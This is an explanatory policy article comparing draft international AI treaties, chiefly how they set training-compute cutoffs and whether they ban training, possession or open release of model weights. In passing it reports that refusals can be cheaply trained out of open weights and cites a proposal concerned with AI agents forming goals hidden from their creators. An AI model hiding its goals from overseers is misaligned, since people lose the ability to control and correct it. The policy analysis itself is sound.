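# How draft AI treaties set the threshold above which open models may not be released

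## Open weights, training compute and the draft treaties

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Since 2023 a handful of research institutes and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would end this practice for the most capable models. Some drafters would ban publishing the parameters, while others would ban the training run itself. Both kinds of ban need a threshold clause that specifies which models or training runs are covered. The clause needs a trigger, the measured fact that brings a model under the ban. Most drafters have chosen the amount of computation used in training, and a few have added tests of what the model can do.

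### What a developer gives away

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program converts a user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve these predictions, and it takes a great deal of hardware and money.

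Developers who keep a model's weights on their own servers can sell access to it while monitoring how customers use it. They can also tighten its refusals, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. An open release gives outsiders the weights themselves. Such releases are often called "open source", but this overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that many leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they don't need to, because the weights contain the result of the training. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further.

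Nobody can take back a release of open weights, because the files can be copied and shared freely, and deleting the original leaves every other copy in place. Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because a model's refusals of dangerous requests come from training and are stored in the same weights as everything else. People who have the weights can bypass those refusals or train them away, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage. Licence terms help little, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited military use.

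The same authors concede that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had occurred by the middle of 2025. So the case for a treaty clause rests mostly on timing. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, a government can order the company to switch it off. If an open model turns out to be dangerous after release, it is too late for anyone to act, so the decision has to rest on facts available before publication. Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct, since the developer can always publish it later, but researchers and firms go without it in the meantime. How much they lose depends heavily on how low the drafters set the threshold.

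### Measuring a training run

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication or addition. Newcomers often confuse the total FLOP used in a training run with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work.

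*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest definitions of the stages of training. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff regard superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. It defines pre-training as the run that first sets a model's parameters, using large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning, which adapts a model with further examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. All further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training, which has its own, lower limit. This rule would cover every open model now in circulation.

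For most language models a short formula gives a decent estimate of the pre-training total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The six is a rule of thumb. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

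DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That sum counts only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, but it is built from many specialised blocks and sends each token through only some of them. Putting the full 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure.

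A single H100 running flawlessly at its rated speed would need about 105 years to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need six and a half years. The formula covers only pre-training and gives an estimate, but the result is close to other figures. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B comes out at about 5 × 10^24. An outsider can count the parameters of any open model from the published file, but a regulator has to rely on the developer's own account or on inspection for the number of training tokens.

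A ban on releasing model weights can have three kinds of trigger. A compute cutoff is a total number of training FLOP above which the ban applies. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give substantial help with a specified severe harm, or carry out the harm itself. A hybrid trigger uses both, for example by requiring tests of every model above a cutoff.

Compute cutoffs are practical because a developer knows the approximate total before a training run begins, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Big runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them rely on training compute, on the grounds that more compute tends to bring more capability and more capability can bring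 more risk. Both links are loose, and the one between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

### Who wrote the drafts

None of the texts comes from a government. Their writers already believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wrote with that in mind.

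Some of the proposals share authors. Andrea Miotti, head of the British campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. The same year, Tolga Bilge proposed the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). In 2024, Miotti and Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport. It is a three-phase plan whose first phase is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

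MIRI's staff have likewise produced two closely related texts. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues. Long stretches of the two match word for word, though the governing bodies differ. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement issued in May 2026, describes the agreement as an example of what governments might sign.

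Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, and their review ends with its own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Barten traces the idea to an opinion piece the Observatory published in *Time* the year before. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a worldwide pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

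The Centre for Future Generations addressed its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* to the governments due to meet in Seoul in May 2024. One of the five recommendations is an outright ban on open-sourcing models above a compute cutoff. Two of its three authors, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel, later wrote *Beyond the Binary* with Alex Petropoulos. *Beyond the Binary* takes a softer position, recommending that developers release models in tiers, according to a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Anyone who cites the Centre in support of a flat cutoff should also cite the later report.

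The Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) published the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors, in 2024. Unlike the other drafts, it uses levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable", and attaches no FLOP figure to them.

| Draft | Authors | Date | Status | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty | Andrea Miotti, Akash Wasil | 2023 | Model treaty by private authors | Compute cutoff |
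| TAISC | Tolga Bilge | 2023 | Treaty proposal by a private author | Compute cutoffs in tiers |
| Recommendations for the South Korea summit | David Janků, Bengüsu Özcan, Max Reddel (Centre for Future Generations) | For the summit of May 2024 | Think-tank advice to governments | Compute cutoff |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten, James Newport | 2024 | Advocacy plan | Training compute as the preferred measure |
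| PauseAI proposal | PauseAI | Version of 9 October 2024 | Campaign proposal | Hybrid: compute, parameter count and expected capability |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Duncan Cass-Beggs and others (CIGI) | 2024 | Think-tank proposal | Level of assessed risk |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Recommendations in a research paper | Hybrid: compute cutoff, then model audits |
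| Tentative draft treaty | Website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Accompanies the 2025 book | Illustrative treaty text | Compute cutoffs |
| MIRI agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025; summary May 2026 | Example agreement by a non-profit | Compute cutoffs, separate for post-training |

Every row but one includes training compute. The nine texts come from half a dozen overlapping groups, so this is weaker agreement than nine independent judgements would be. The drafters also present their figures more tentatively than the clauses alone might suggest. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text calls its own numerical thresholds guesses and says its drafters are not policymakers and have no expertise in international law.

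PauseAI proposes an unusual hybrid trigger, based on whether developers expect a model's capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Someone must therefore forecast a model's capabilities before training it, which PauseAI acknowledges may be hard to enforce. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty takes a more conventional approach, using compute as a first filter. Government AI safety institutes then examine models above the compute threshold, and member states must pause development if the institutes judge the risk unacceptable.

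The drafts also vary in how close they are to legal language. MIRI's agreement has fifteen articles and twenty numbered definitions, and is ready for a diplomat to edit. The Centre for Future Generations covered open release in two short paragraphs.

Several other documents in the same debate are not draft treaties. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, outlines limits on the total compute of a training run and the speed at which a finished model may run, starting with action by the United States alone. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for worldwide compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them, but does not draft the clauses. Some 200 experts and former officials have called on governments to agree "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggest a binding treaty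 as an eventual outcome but do not demand specific next steps.

### Where governments stand

No government appears to have formally proposed any of these texts, or a comparable one of its own, by early October 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the political will for their agreement did not exist.

Governments have used compute thresholds for milder purposes than prohibiting releases. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same initial threshold, but the governor vetoed it. These measures give treaty drafters a precedent for counting FLOP in law but not for a prohibition, since a company above the EU threshold may still publish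 its weights if it meets its obligations.

Diplomacy has so far favored open release. The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 endorsed the development of open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues criticize the text for not distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. They also report that, as of July 2025, support was growing in the White House for making the United States the world leader in open-weight AI. A ban on release would require reversing both positions.

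Nearly every draft depends on the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four months earlier, MIRI had set out a possible route to its agreement. The two governments would first promise jointly not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would track chips domestically. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only after that negotiate verifiable limits on training. An incident channel fits the second step. Neither government has announced negotiations on the limits, which would have to come before any threshold for open models.

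## Which act the threshold forbids: training, possession or release

A FLOP threshold has no legal effect until a drafter specifies which act is forbidden above it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and MIRI's agreement, by Scher and colleagues, both set an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Downloading a model trained above that limit would be illegal under the 2023 treaty but not under MIRI's agreement. Neither text mentions publishing weights. The Centre for Future Generations explicitly asked governments to prohibit open release, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

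### Banning possession

Under Article II(1) of the compute cap treaty, each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the upper limit, which the treaty calls the Moratorium Threshold. The list does not include publication, and none of the treaty's nine definitions covers these five terms. However, "transfer" very probably covers open release, because a developer who puts weights on a public website gives them to everyone who downloads them. "Deployment" may cover it too.

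It would be risky to leave open whether a ban on transfer covers publication. According to the online essay *The open weight paradox*, a US export-control rule on AI models made a broad exception for public weights, which left most open-source development outside the rule. A rule can therefore restrict transfer without restricting publication, and a state that wanted to protect its open developers could read the treaty that way. Older treaties have tighter wording, which Scher and colleagues quote as precedent for other clauses. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The Chemical Weapons Convention bans transfer to anyone, "directly or indirectly". Either phrase would make it much harder to argue that publication is exempt.

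The words "possession" and "use" extend the ban to people who download models, which makes it very hard to enforce. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025. Article II also makes no exception for older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, many of them with public weights. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. States that joined the 2023 treaty would have to outlaw every private copy of it from the first day. A negotiator could easily miss this, because the treaty's summary describes Article II as an agreement not to *develop* systems above the limit.

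Between 10^21 FLOP, the treaty's Danger Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, states must instead regulate "development and use", and anyone who develops or uses such a system must show that they follow appropriate safeguards. Open release remains formally lawful in this band, but every downloader would have to show that they follow safeguards too. One of the suggested safeguards is information security, which is difficult to reconcile with publishing the weights.

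Article II(4) bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of training compute, but the ban again covers only "development and use". Read literally, it would let someone keep or share the weights of a human-level model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, as long as nobody ran it, which looks like an oversight. The emergency provisions have a similar weakness. Article IV(1) requires plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but its example is withdrawing API access (customers' connection to a model on the developer's servers), which wouldn't affect copies on other people's machines.

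### Banning the training run

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, applies the ban at training, before anyone can possess or release a model. Article IV requires states to prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards they would also need to police how people run it, which takes more invasive controls. If the ban works, there is no new model above the limit for anyone to publish, steal or leak.

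The agreement's technical body may, however, authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, and Article IV does not make closed weights a condition. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before training starts. In MIRI's *Article IV*, the version that accompanies the book, thirty days without an answer count as approval unless the agency asks for more time. Since either inspector can refuse, a government that disliked open release could withhold approval until the developer promised to keep the weights closed. Without such a promise, the developer of an approved model could publish it.

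Models that predate the agreement are a much bigger group of exceptions. In their notes on Article IV, the drafters concede that it is not feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. They would instead use the 10^23 cap on post-training to limit large modifications to those models.

The concession is realistic, but the text permits more than the concession requires. Some models from before the agreement will still be closed when it takes effect. A company could train a model at 10^25 FLOP the year before and publish it the year after without breaking any of the fifteen articles. The technical body might be able to close this gap, since Article II(3) allows it to elaborate the list of "dangerous AI activities", but a sentence in the treaty would be safer. In an appendix on what governments could do today, the drafters suggest that the United States work with China on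 standards for open weights and evaluations, covering risks such as biological weapons, but they don't address open weights in the articles.

The cap on modifications is also a weaker barrier than it looks. On the drafters' own assumptions about chip speed, the sixteen H100s they would leave unmonitored could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. And useful changes can take far less. The blog post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which people can now turn into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, by training it on only 1,000 worked examples. Suppose that each example is 10,000 tokens long. One pass through them takes:

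C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about four thousand times below the cap.

Article VIII(4) of MIRI's agreement forbids states to assist or share banned research, including by publishing it. PauseAI likewise suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms and of methods for running models more efficiently, partly because a better algorithm could bring a sudden jump in capability. Both provisions are about methods. A file of weights is the product of a method, so it would be a stretch to prosecute someone who posted only the weights for publishing research.

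### Banning release alone

The Centre for Future Generations recommended that governments prohibit open-sourcing any model that took 10^25 FLOP or more to train. Training such a model would remain lawful, subject to regulation. The Centre reasons that building an advanced model takes a lot of money and expertise, but misusing one can be cheap once its code and weights are public.

The same document also recommends banning the *development* of "long-term planning agents", systems that can carry out complex strategies and form goals hidden from their creators, until developers know how to make them transparent and controllable. The concern here is that developers would lose control, whereas the document's proposed ban on release was a response to the risk of misuse by outsiders.

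The act a treaty forbids should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. A release ban makes it harder for outsiders to get a model they could use to design a weapon. It does nothing about a closed model that escapes its developer's control, which is the outcome that most worries Scher and colleagues. They make a similar point about the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans using and transferring such weapons but whose main clause does not stop a state from building or testing one. A state can store an untested laser without much danger to its neighbours, but if the drafters are right about superintelligence, there is no comparably safe way to keep a superintelligent model.

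The Centre's term, "open-sourcing", is a poor one for a treaty because a developer who withheld the training data could argue that its model was never open source, and many software engineers would agree. "Publishing the weights" would leave less room for that argument.

Under a release-only ban, a company could also still sell access to its model, use it internally, or send the weights to a cloud provider or a friendly government. Each additional copy is another chance for a leak. If a thief posts stolen weights, the company has not open-sourced anything, so the ban would also need to require companies to keep their weights secure. A working training ban avoids this problem for new models above the limit. Models below it could still leak, possibly from MIRI's technical body, which may demand copies of models from monitored runs, including the finished version.

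### Checking and enforcing each ban

Open release is easy to detect because its purpose is to let people find the files, but by the time it is detected, the violation is complete. A large training run can take weeks or months, so inspectors have some chance of catching it midway. The compute cap treaty would require states to test their ability to halt a run before, or immediately after, it crosses the limit, but they could not plan to halt an upload in this way.

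Catching a training run midway requires a large inspection system. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility, where it would be continuously monitored. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A release ban would not need this system, because a government could enforce it against the developers it already knows about and the websites that host their files.

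The three bans also bind very different numbers of people. A training ban applies mainly to those who run large computing clusters, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. A release ban has to bind developers and their employees, and should also bind anyone who reposts the files. A possession ban applies to everyone who could store a copy of the model.

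Countries outside the treaty are a problem for every version of the ban, but especially for a release-only ban. Özcan and colleagues describe open models catching up with closed ones within a few months. If one outside country let its laboratories publish their models, people inside the treaty area could download a comparable model soon after their own developers had agreed to withhold theirs. Downloading it would not be an offence under a release-only ban.

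### One model under four drafts

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much compute as the DeepSeek-V3 run used. It keeps the model closed for a year and then publishes the weights. For the table, suppose also that each draft is in force throughout and that the laboratory has no special exemption.

| Draft and limit | Training | Closed year | Publication | Download and use |
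|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 10^24 FLOP | Unlawful | Unlawful, as possession and use | Unlawful, if "transfer" or "deployment" includes it | Unlawful |
| Scher and colleagues, 10^24 FLOP | Unlawful | No separate ban | No separate ban | Use lawful; large modifications unlawful |
| Centre for Future Generations, 10^25 FLOP | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
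| *Keep the Future Human*, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Lawful | Lawful below the speed limit | Neither limit applies to publication | Lawful below the speed limit |

The only draft in the table that explicitly bans open release would allow this one, because the model falls below its threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, is above the threshold. If governments had adopted the Centre's recommendation at the summit, Meta could still have trained the model and sold access to it, but publishing the weights would have been illegal.

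Under MIRI's agreement, the laboratory in the example must have trained its model secretly or in open defiance. A government that discovers this during the closed year has to report it, but the duty to halt a training run has no effect on one that finished months ago. If the agreement's Executive Council finds a violation, it may impose further "restrictions on AI activities", which could presumably include an order not to publish. It can also require the laboratory's country to give up AI hardware, but neither measure would help after publication.

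The speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* would barely restrict people who download a model. The limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, so thousands of people could each run a copy without approaching it. Under PauseAI's proposal, whether the threshold applies to a model depends partly on whether the laboratory expected it to exceed GPT-4. *The open weight paradox* describes DeepSeek-V3 as approaching GPT-4's level on several benchmarks, so a laboratory training a model of similar quality could honestly have predicted that it would exceed GPT-4 or that it would not.

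If a laboratory finishes training a model above the threshold the day before the treaty takes effect, MIRI's agreement allows it to keep the model and publish it a year later. Under the 2023 treaty, even the laboratory's own copy becomes illegal once the treaty takes effect. A release ban applies regardless of when a model was trained, which is a strong reason to include one even in a treaty that mainly restricts training.

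### Matching the measure to the act

A training ban needs a measure that is available before training begins, which favors compute. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they settled for limiting FLOP. Their agreement requires an estimate of total FLOP before any monitored run begins.

The decision to ban a model's release can be made after training. In the example, the laboratory had a finished model on its servers for a year, which is ample time for outside testers to examine it. Permission to publish could depend on their results, so a developer whose model passed would not be barred from releasing it merely because the training run was large.

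*We have no plan for preventing loss of control* argues for judging open models by their training compute and their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because capability tests only show abilities that people can bring out today. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the cheap method for turning it into a reasoning model did not exist, so no test could have shown what people would be able to do with the same weights seven months later.

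The objection is convincing about passed tests, but a failed test is still good grounds for withholding a model, however little compute went into it. So a drafter who wants to restrict both training and release should write two clauses. The training clause needs a compute cutoff. The release clause can use test results, perhaps with a compute cutoff as a backstop. It should apply to anyone who publishes or reposts the weights, no matter when the developer trained the model.

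## Setting and counting a training-compute cutoff

The drafts that ban training above a fixed amount of compute set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Both the lowest and the highest limits come from writers who want to prevent superintelligence, so different aims do not explain the thousandfold gap.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and the last column of the table scales that estimate. It is roughly the price of renting the chips and excludes staff, data and failed experiments. The figures for TAISC and PauseAI come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues, and the 10^27 limit comes from Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

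| Draft | Cutoff in FLOP | What applies above it | Rough chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^21 | Regulation and safeguards | $1,000 |
| | 10^24 | Ban | $1 million |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | $10,000 |
| | 10^23 | Ban on post-training | $100,000 |
| | 10^24 | Ban on training | $1 million |
| TAISC | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models | $100,000 |
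| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban, including for the joint laboratory | $25 million |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | One part of its hybrid trigger | $10 million |
| Centre for Future Generations | 10^25 | Ban on open release | $10 million |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 | Registration with a regulator | $10 million |
| | 10^27 | Ban | $1 billion |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Left open | Audits, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable | – |

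The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives no number because it would let government AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. Scholefield and colleagues cite *A Narrow Path* for its choice of measure, not for a figure. *A Narrow Path* favors compute over parameter count because compute is easier to monitor.

Four of the drafts also set a lower threshold, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the compute at which the ban applies, above which states license or monitor training runs. Because of this gap, a run that turns out twice as large as planned is still in a range that regulators can see, and regulators have some warning before any developer reaches the ban.

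### How MIRI chose its numbers

The 2023 treaty gives no reason for choosing 10^24. MIRI's staff have published their reasoning at length. They begin by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself.

Scaling laws are curves relating the compute used in pre-training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. A company trains several small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends it to forecast the loss of a much larger model. To set a cutoff this way, a treaty drafter would also have to connect loss to scores on some test, and then connect those scores to the ability to do harm. MIRI considers the second connection notoriously difficult. The curve also assumes that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

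MIRI therefore based its limit on existing models. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues place the 10^24 limit slightly below the compute of models "near the state of the art as of August 2025", such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24). They expect models below the limit to be safe with current algorithms, and they want some margin in case algorithms improve.

How much margin the limit leaves depends on which models it is compared with. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods would use up that margin in one year, while MIRI expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force. But MIRI's later explanation accurately describes the limit as "far lower than today's frontier models". Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of the time took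 around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times the limit, and on that comparison the margin would last more than five years. Anyone defending 10^24 in a negotiation should decide which comparison they mean.

The same estimate largely explains the thousandfold gap between the drafts. A cap of 10^27 is about double the largest runs of 2025, so it would have allowed existing systems and stopped the next generation. MIRI's limit would restrict new training to a level that the leading companies had passed long before. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

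The fog argument supports a low limit but not a specific one, since 10^23 would be safer still. There are two reasons to set the limit higher. A low limit would make the world give up valuable AI systems, and larger runs are easier to detect. MIRI observes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run, but its staff chose not to give this much weight. They also note that the limit depends on the treaty's purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop any improvement on today's models, and would set the limit lower than someone who only wants to prevent superintelligence.

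MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The 10^22 FLOP threshold is a second gamble, because runs below it are not inspected and could use methods that researchers had developed illegally. Scher and colleagues report that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. They also wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not exceed by accident.

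Drafters of a ban on open release would have to redo part of this reasoning. MIRI judges that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", meaning loss of control, but also reports in the same document that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. A company that keeps such a model on its own servers can at least try to block requests for that help. So a model could be acceptable under MIRI's test and still be a poor candidate for open release.

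Scher and colleagues cite as precedent arms treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The comparison works for training runs and chips but works badly for open models, because a navy can locate all its ships but no one can locate every copy of a released model.

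Any exact figure will look arbitrary. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* answers that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too, and governments set speed limits anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to drawing a line at all, but it helps less in choosing where to draw it, because road authorities have decades of accident records and treaty drafters have no equivalent for FLOP. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 about 98 statements on the subject. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but the paper still describes the right levels as unclear.

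### Checking the limit against the hardware

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, so they checked how far such a cluster could get. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assumed 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The cluster's real speed is then:

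16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the time to reach it:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could cross the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues call a two-year run "somewhat impractical". MIRI adds that it would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

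The two years could shrink if developers train in 4-bit arithmetic. The agreement defines a chip's capacity as its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a newer chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed has the same official capacity in both formats. At the same utilisation, sixteen H100-equivalents of such chips could perform 10^24 4-bit operations in one year. If 4-bit training becomes routine, the drafters will have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters or accept a shorter margin. They already mention lowering it to eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision.

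The same calculation raises a problem for the 2023 treaty, whose regulation starts at 10^21 FLOP. If every operation counts equally, one H100 under these assumptions reaches that threshold in twelve days. A student could rent the chip for about a thousand dollars and would then have to show compliance with safeguards such as information security or third-party auditing.

### Precision and the meaning of one operation

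Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and developers have moved much of their training from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8. A treaty that counts operations therefore has to specify how many bits those operations use.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". Scher and colleagues count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the developer's format, "whichever is higher". DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, most of them in 8-bit format, so the run is a good test of these two counting rules.

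| Wording | Official count | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty, counting only true 32-bit operations | A small fraction of the total | Very probably not |
| 2023 treaty, treating four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation | 8.3 × 10^23 | No |
| 2023 treaty, ignoring the format | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

The 2023 treaty's drafters probably intended the third reading, or hadn't considered the question. But DeepSeek's lawyers would have two reasonable arguments that the run was legal, and the more literal one would make almost any modern training run legal.

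The later definition closes this gap. If an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, the equivalent count for V3 is 1.65 × 10^24, which is lower than the unadjusted total, so the unadjusted total applies. If a developer goes back to 32-bit arithmetic, the equivalent count is double the total and the run uses up its allowance twice as fast, so developers gain nothing by changing the format. The rule is a little unfair to 8-bit training, because an 8-bit operation may contribute less to the finished model than a 16-bit one. Negotiators could add an annex that weights each format according to experiments with models that differ only in format. But a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about where the limit belongs, and every weight would give developers something to exploit.

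A smaller ambiguity is whether repeated calculations count toward the limit. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. If they do this throughout the model, each token takes eight operations per active parameter instead of the usual six. A run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula would then actually use about 1.07 × 10^24, which is over the limit. Scher and colleagues base their measure on the operations "done", which appears to include the repeats. A regulator who used the formula would leave them out. Either rule is workable, but the treaty text should specify one.

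### Which training belongs to the model

Few models now come from a single training run. Developers train a base model, train it further in several stages, use other models to generate training data, and discard many failed attempts. A cutoff applied to each run separately can miss most of this compute.

Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, as long as the process changes the model's parameters. But their limits apply to each run, and the definitions and Article IV leave open whether successive runs on one model count together. Inspectors would notice someone splitting a large post-training run into pieces of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, because each piece would need their approval. A hundred pieces just under 10^22 FLOP would escape their notice and add up to nearly 10^24.

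Keep the Future Human adds everything together. Its basic idea is a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed a model's output. A fine-tuned model carries the compute of the original model, of the fine-tuning and of any work to prepare the data. A distilled model, which learns by imitating a larger one, also carries the larger model's training. The two approaches can give wildly different results:

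| Case | Scher and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning to a model that took 10^24 | 10^22, against the post-training limit | 1.01 × 10^24 |
| A small model takes 10^23 FLOP and learns from the answers of one that took 5 × 10^26 | 10^23 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| A team trains fifty trial models at 5 × 10^22 each and keeps one | Up to 2.5 × 10^24, if the trials are one search | 5 × 10^22 |
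| A developer trains four models at 5 × 10^23 each and merges them | Four runs of 5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |

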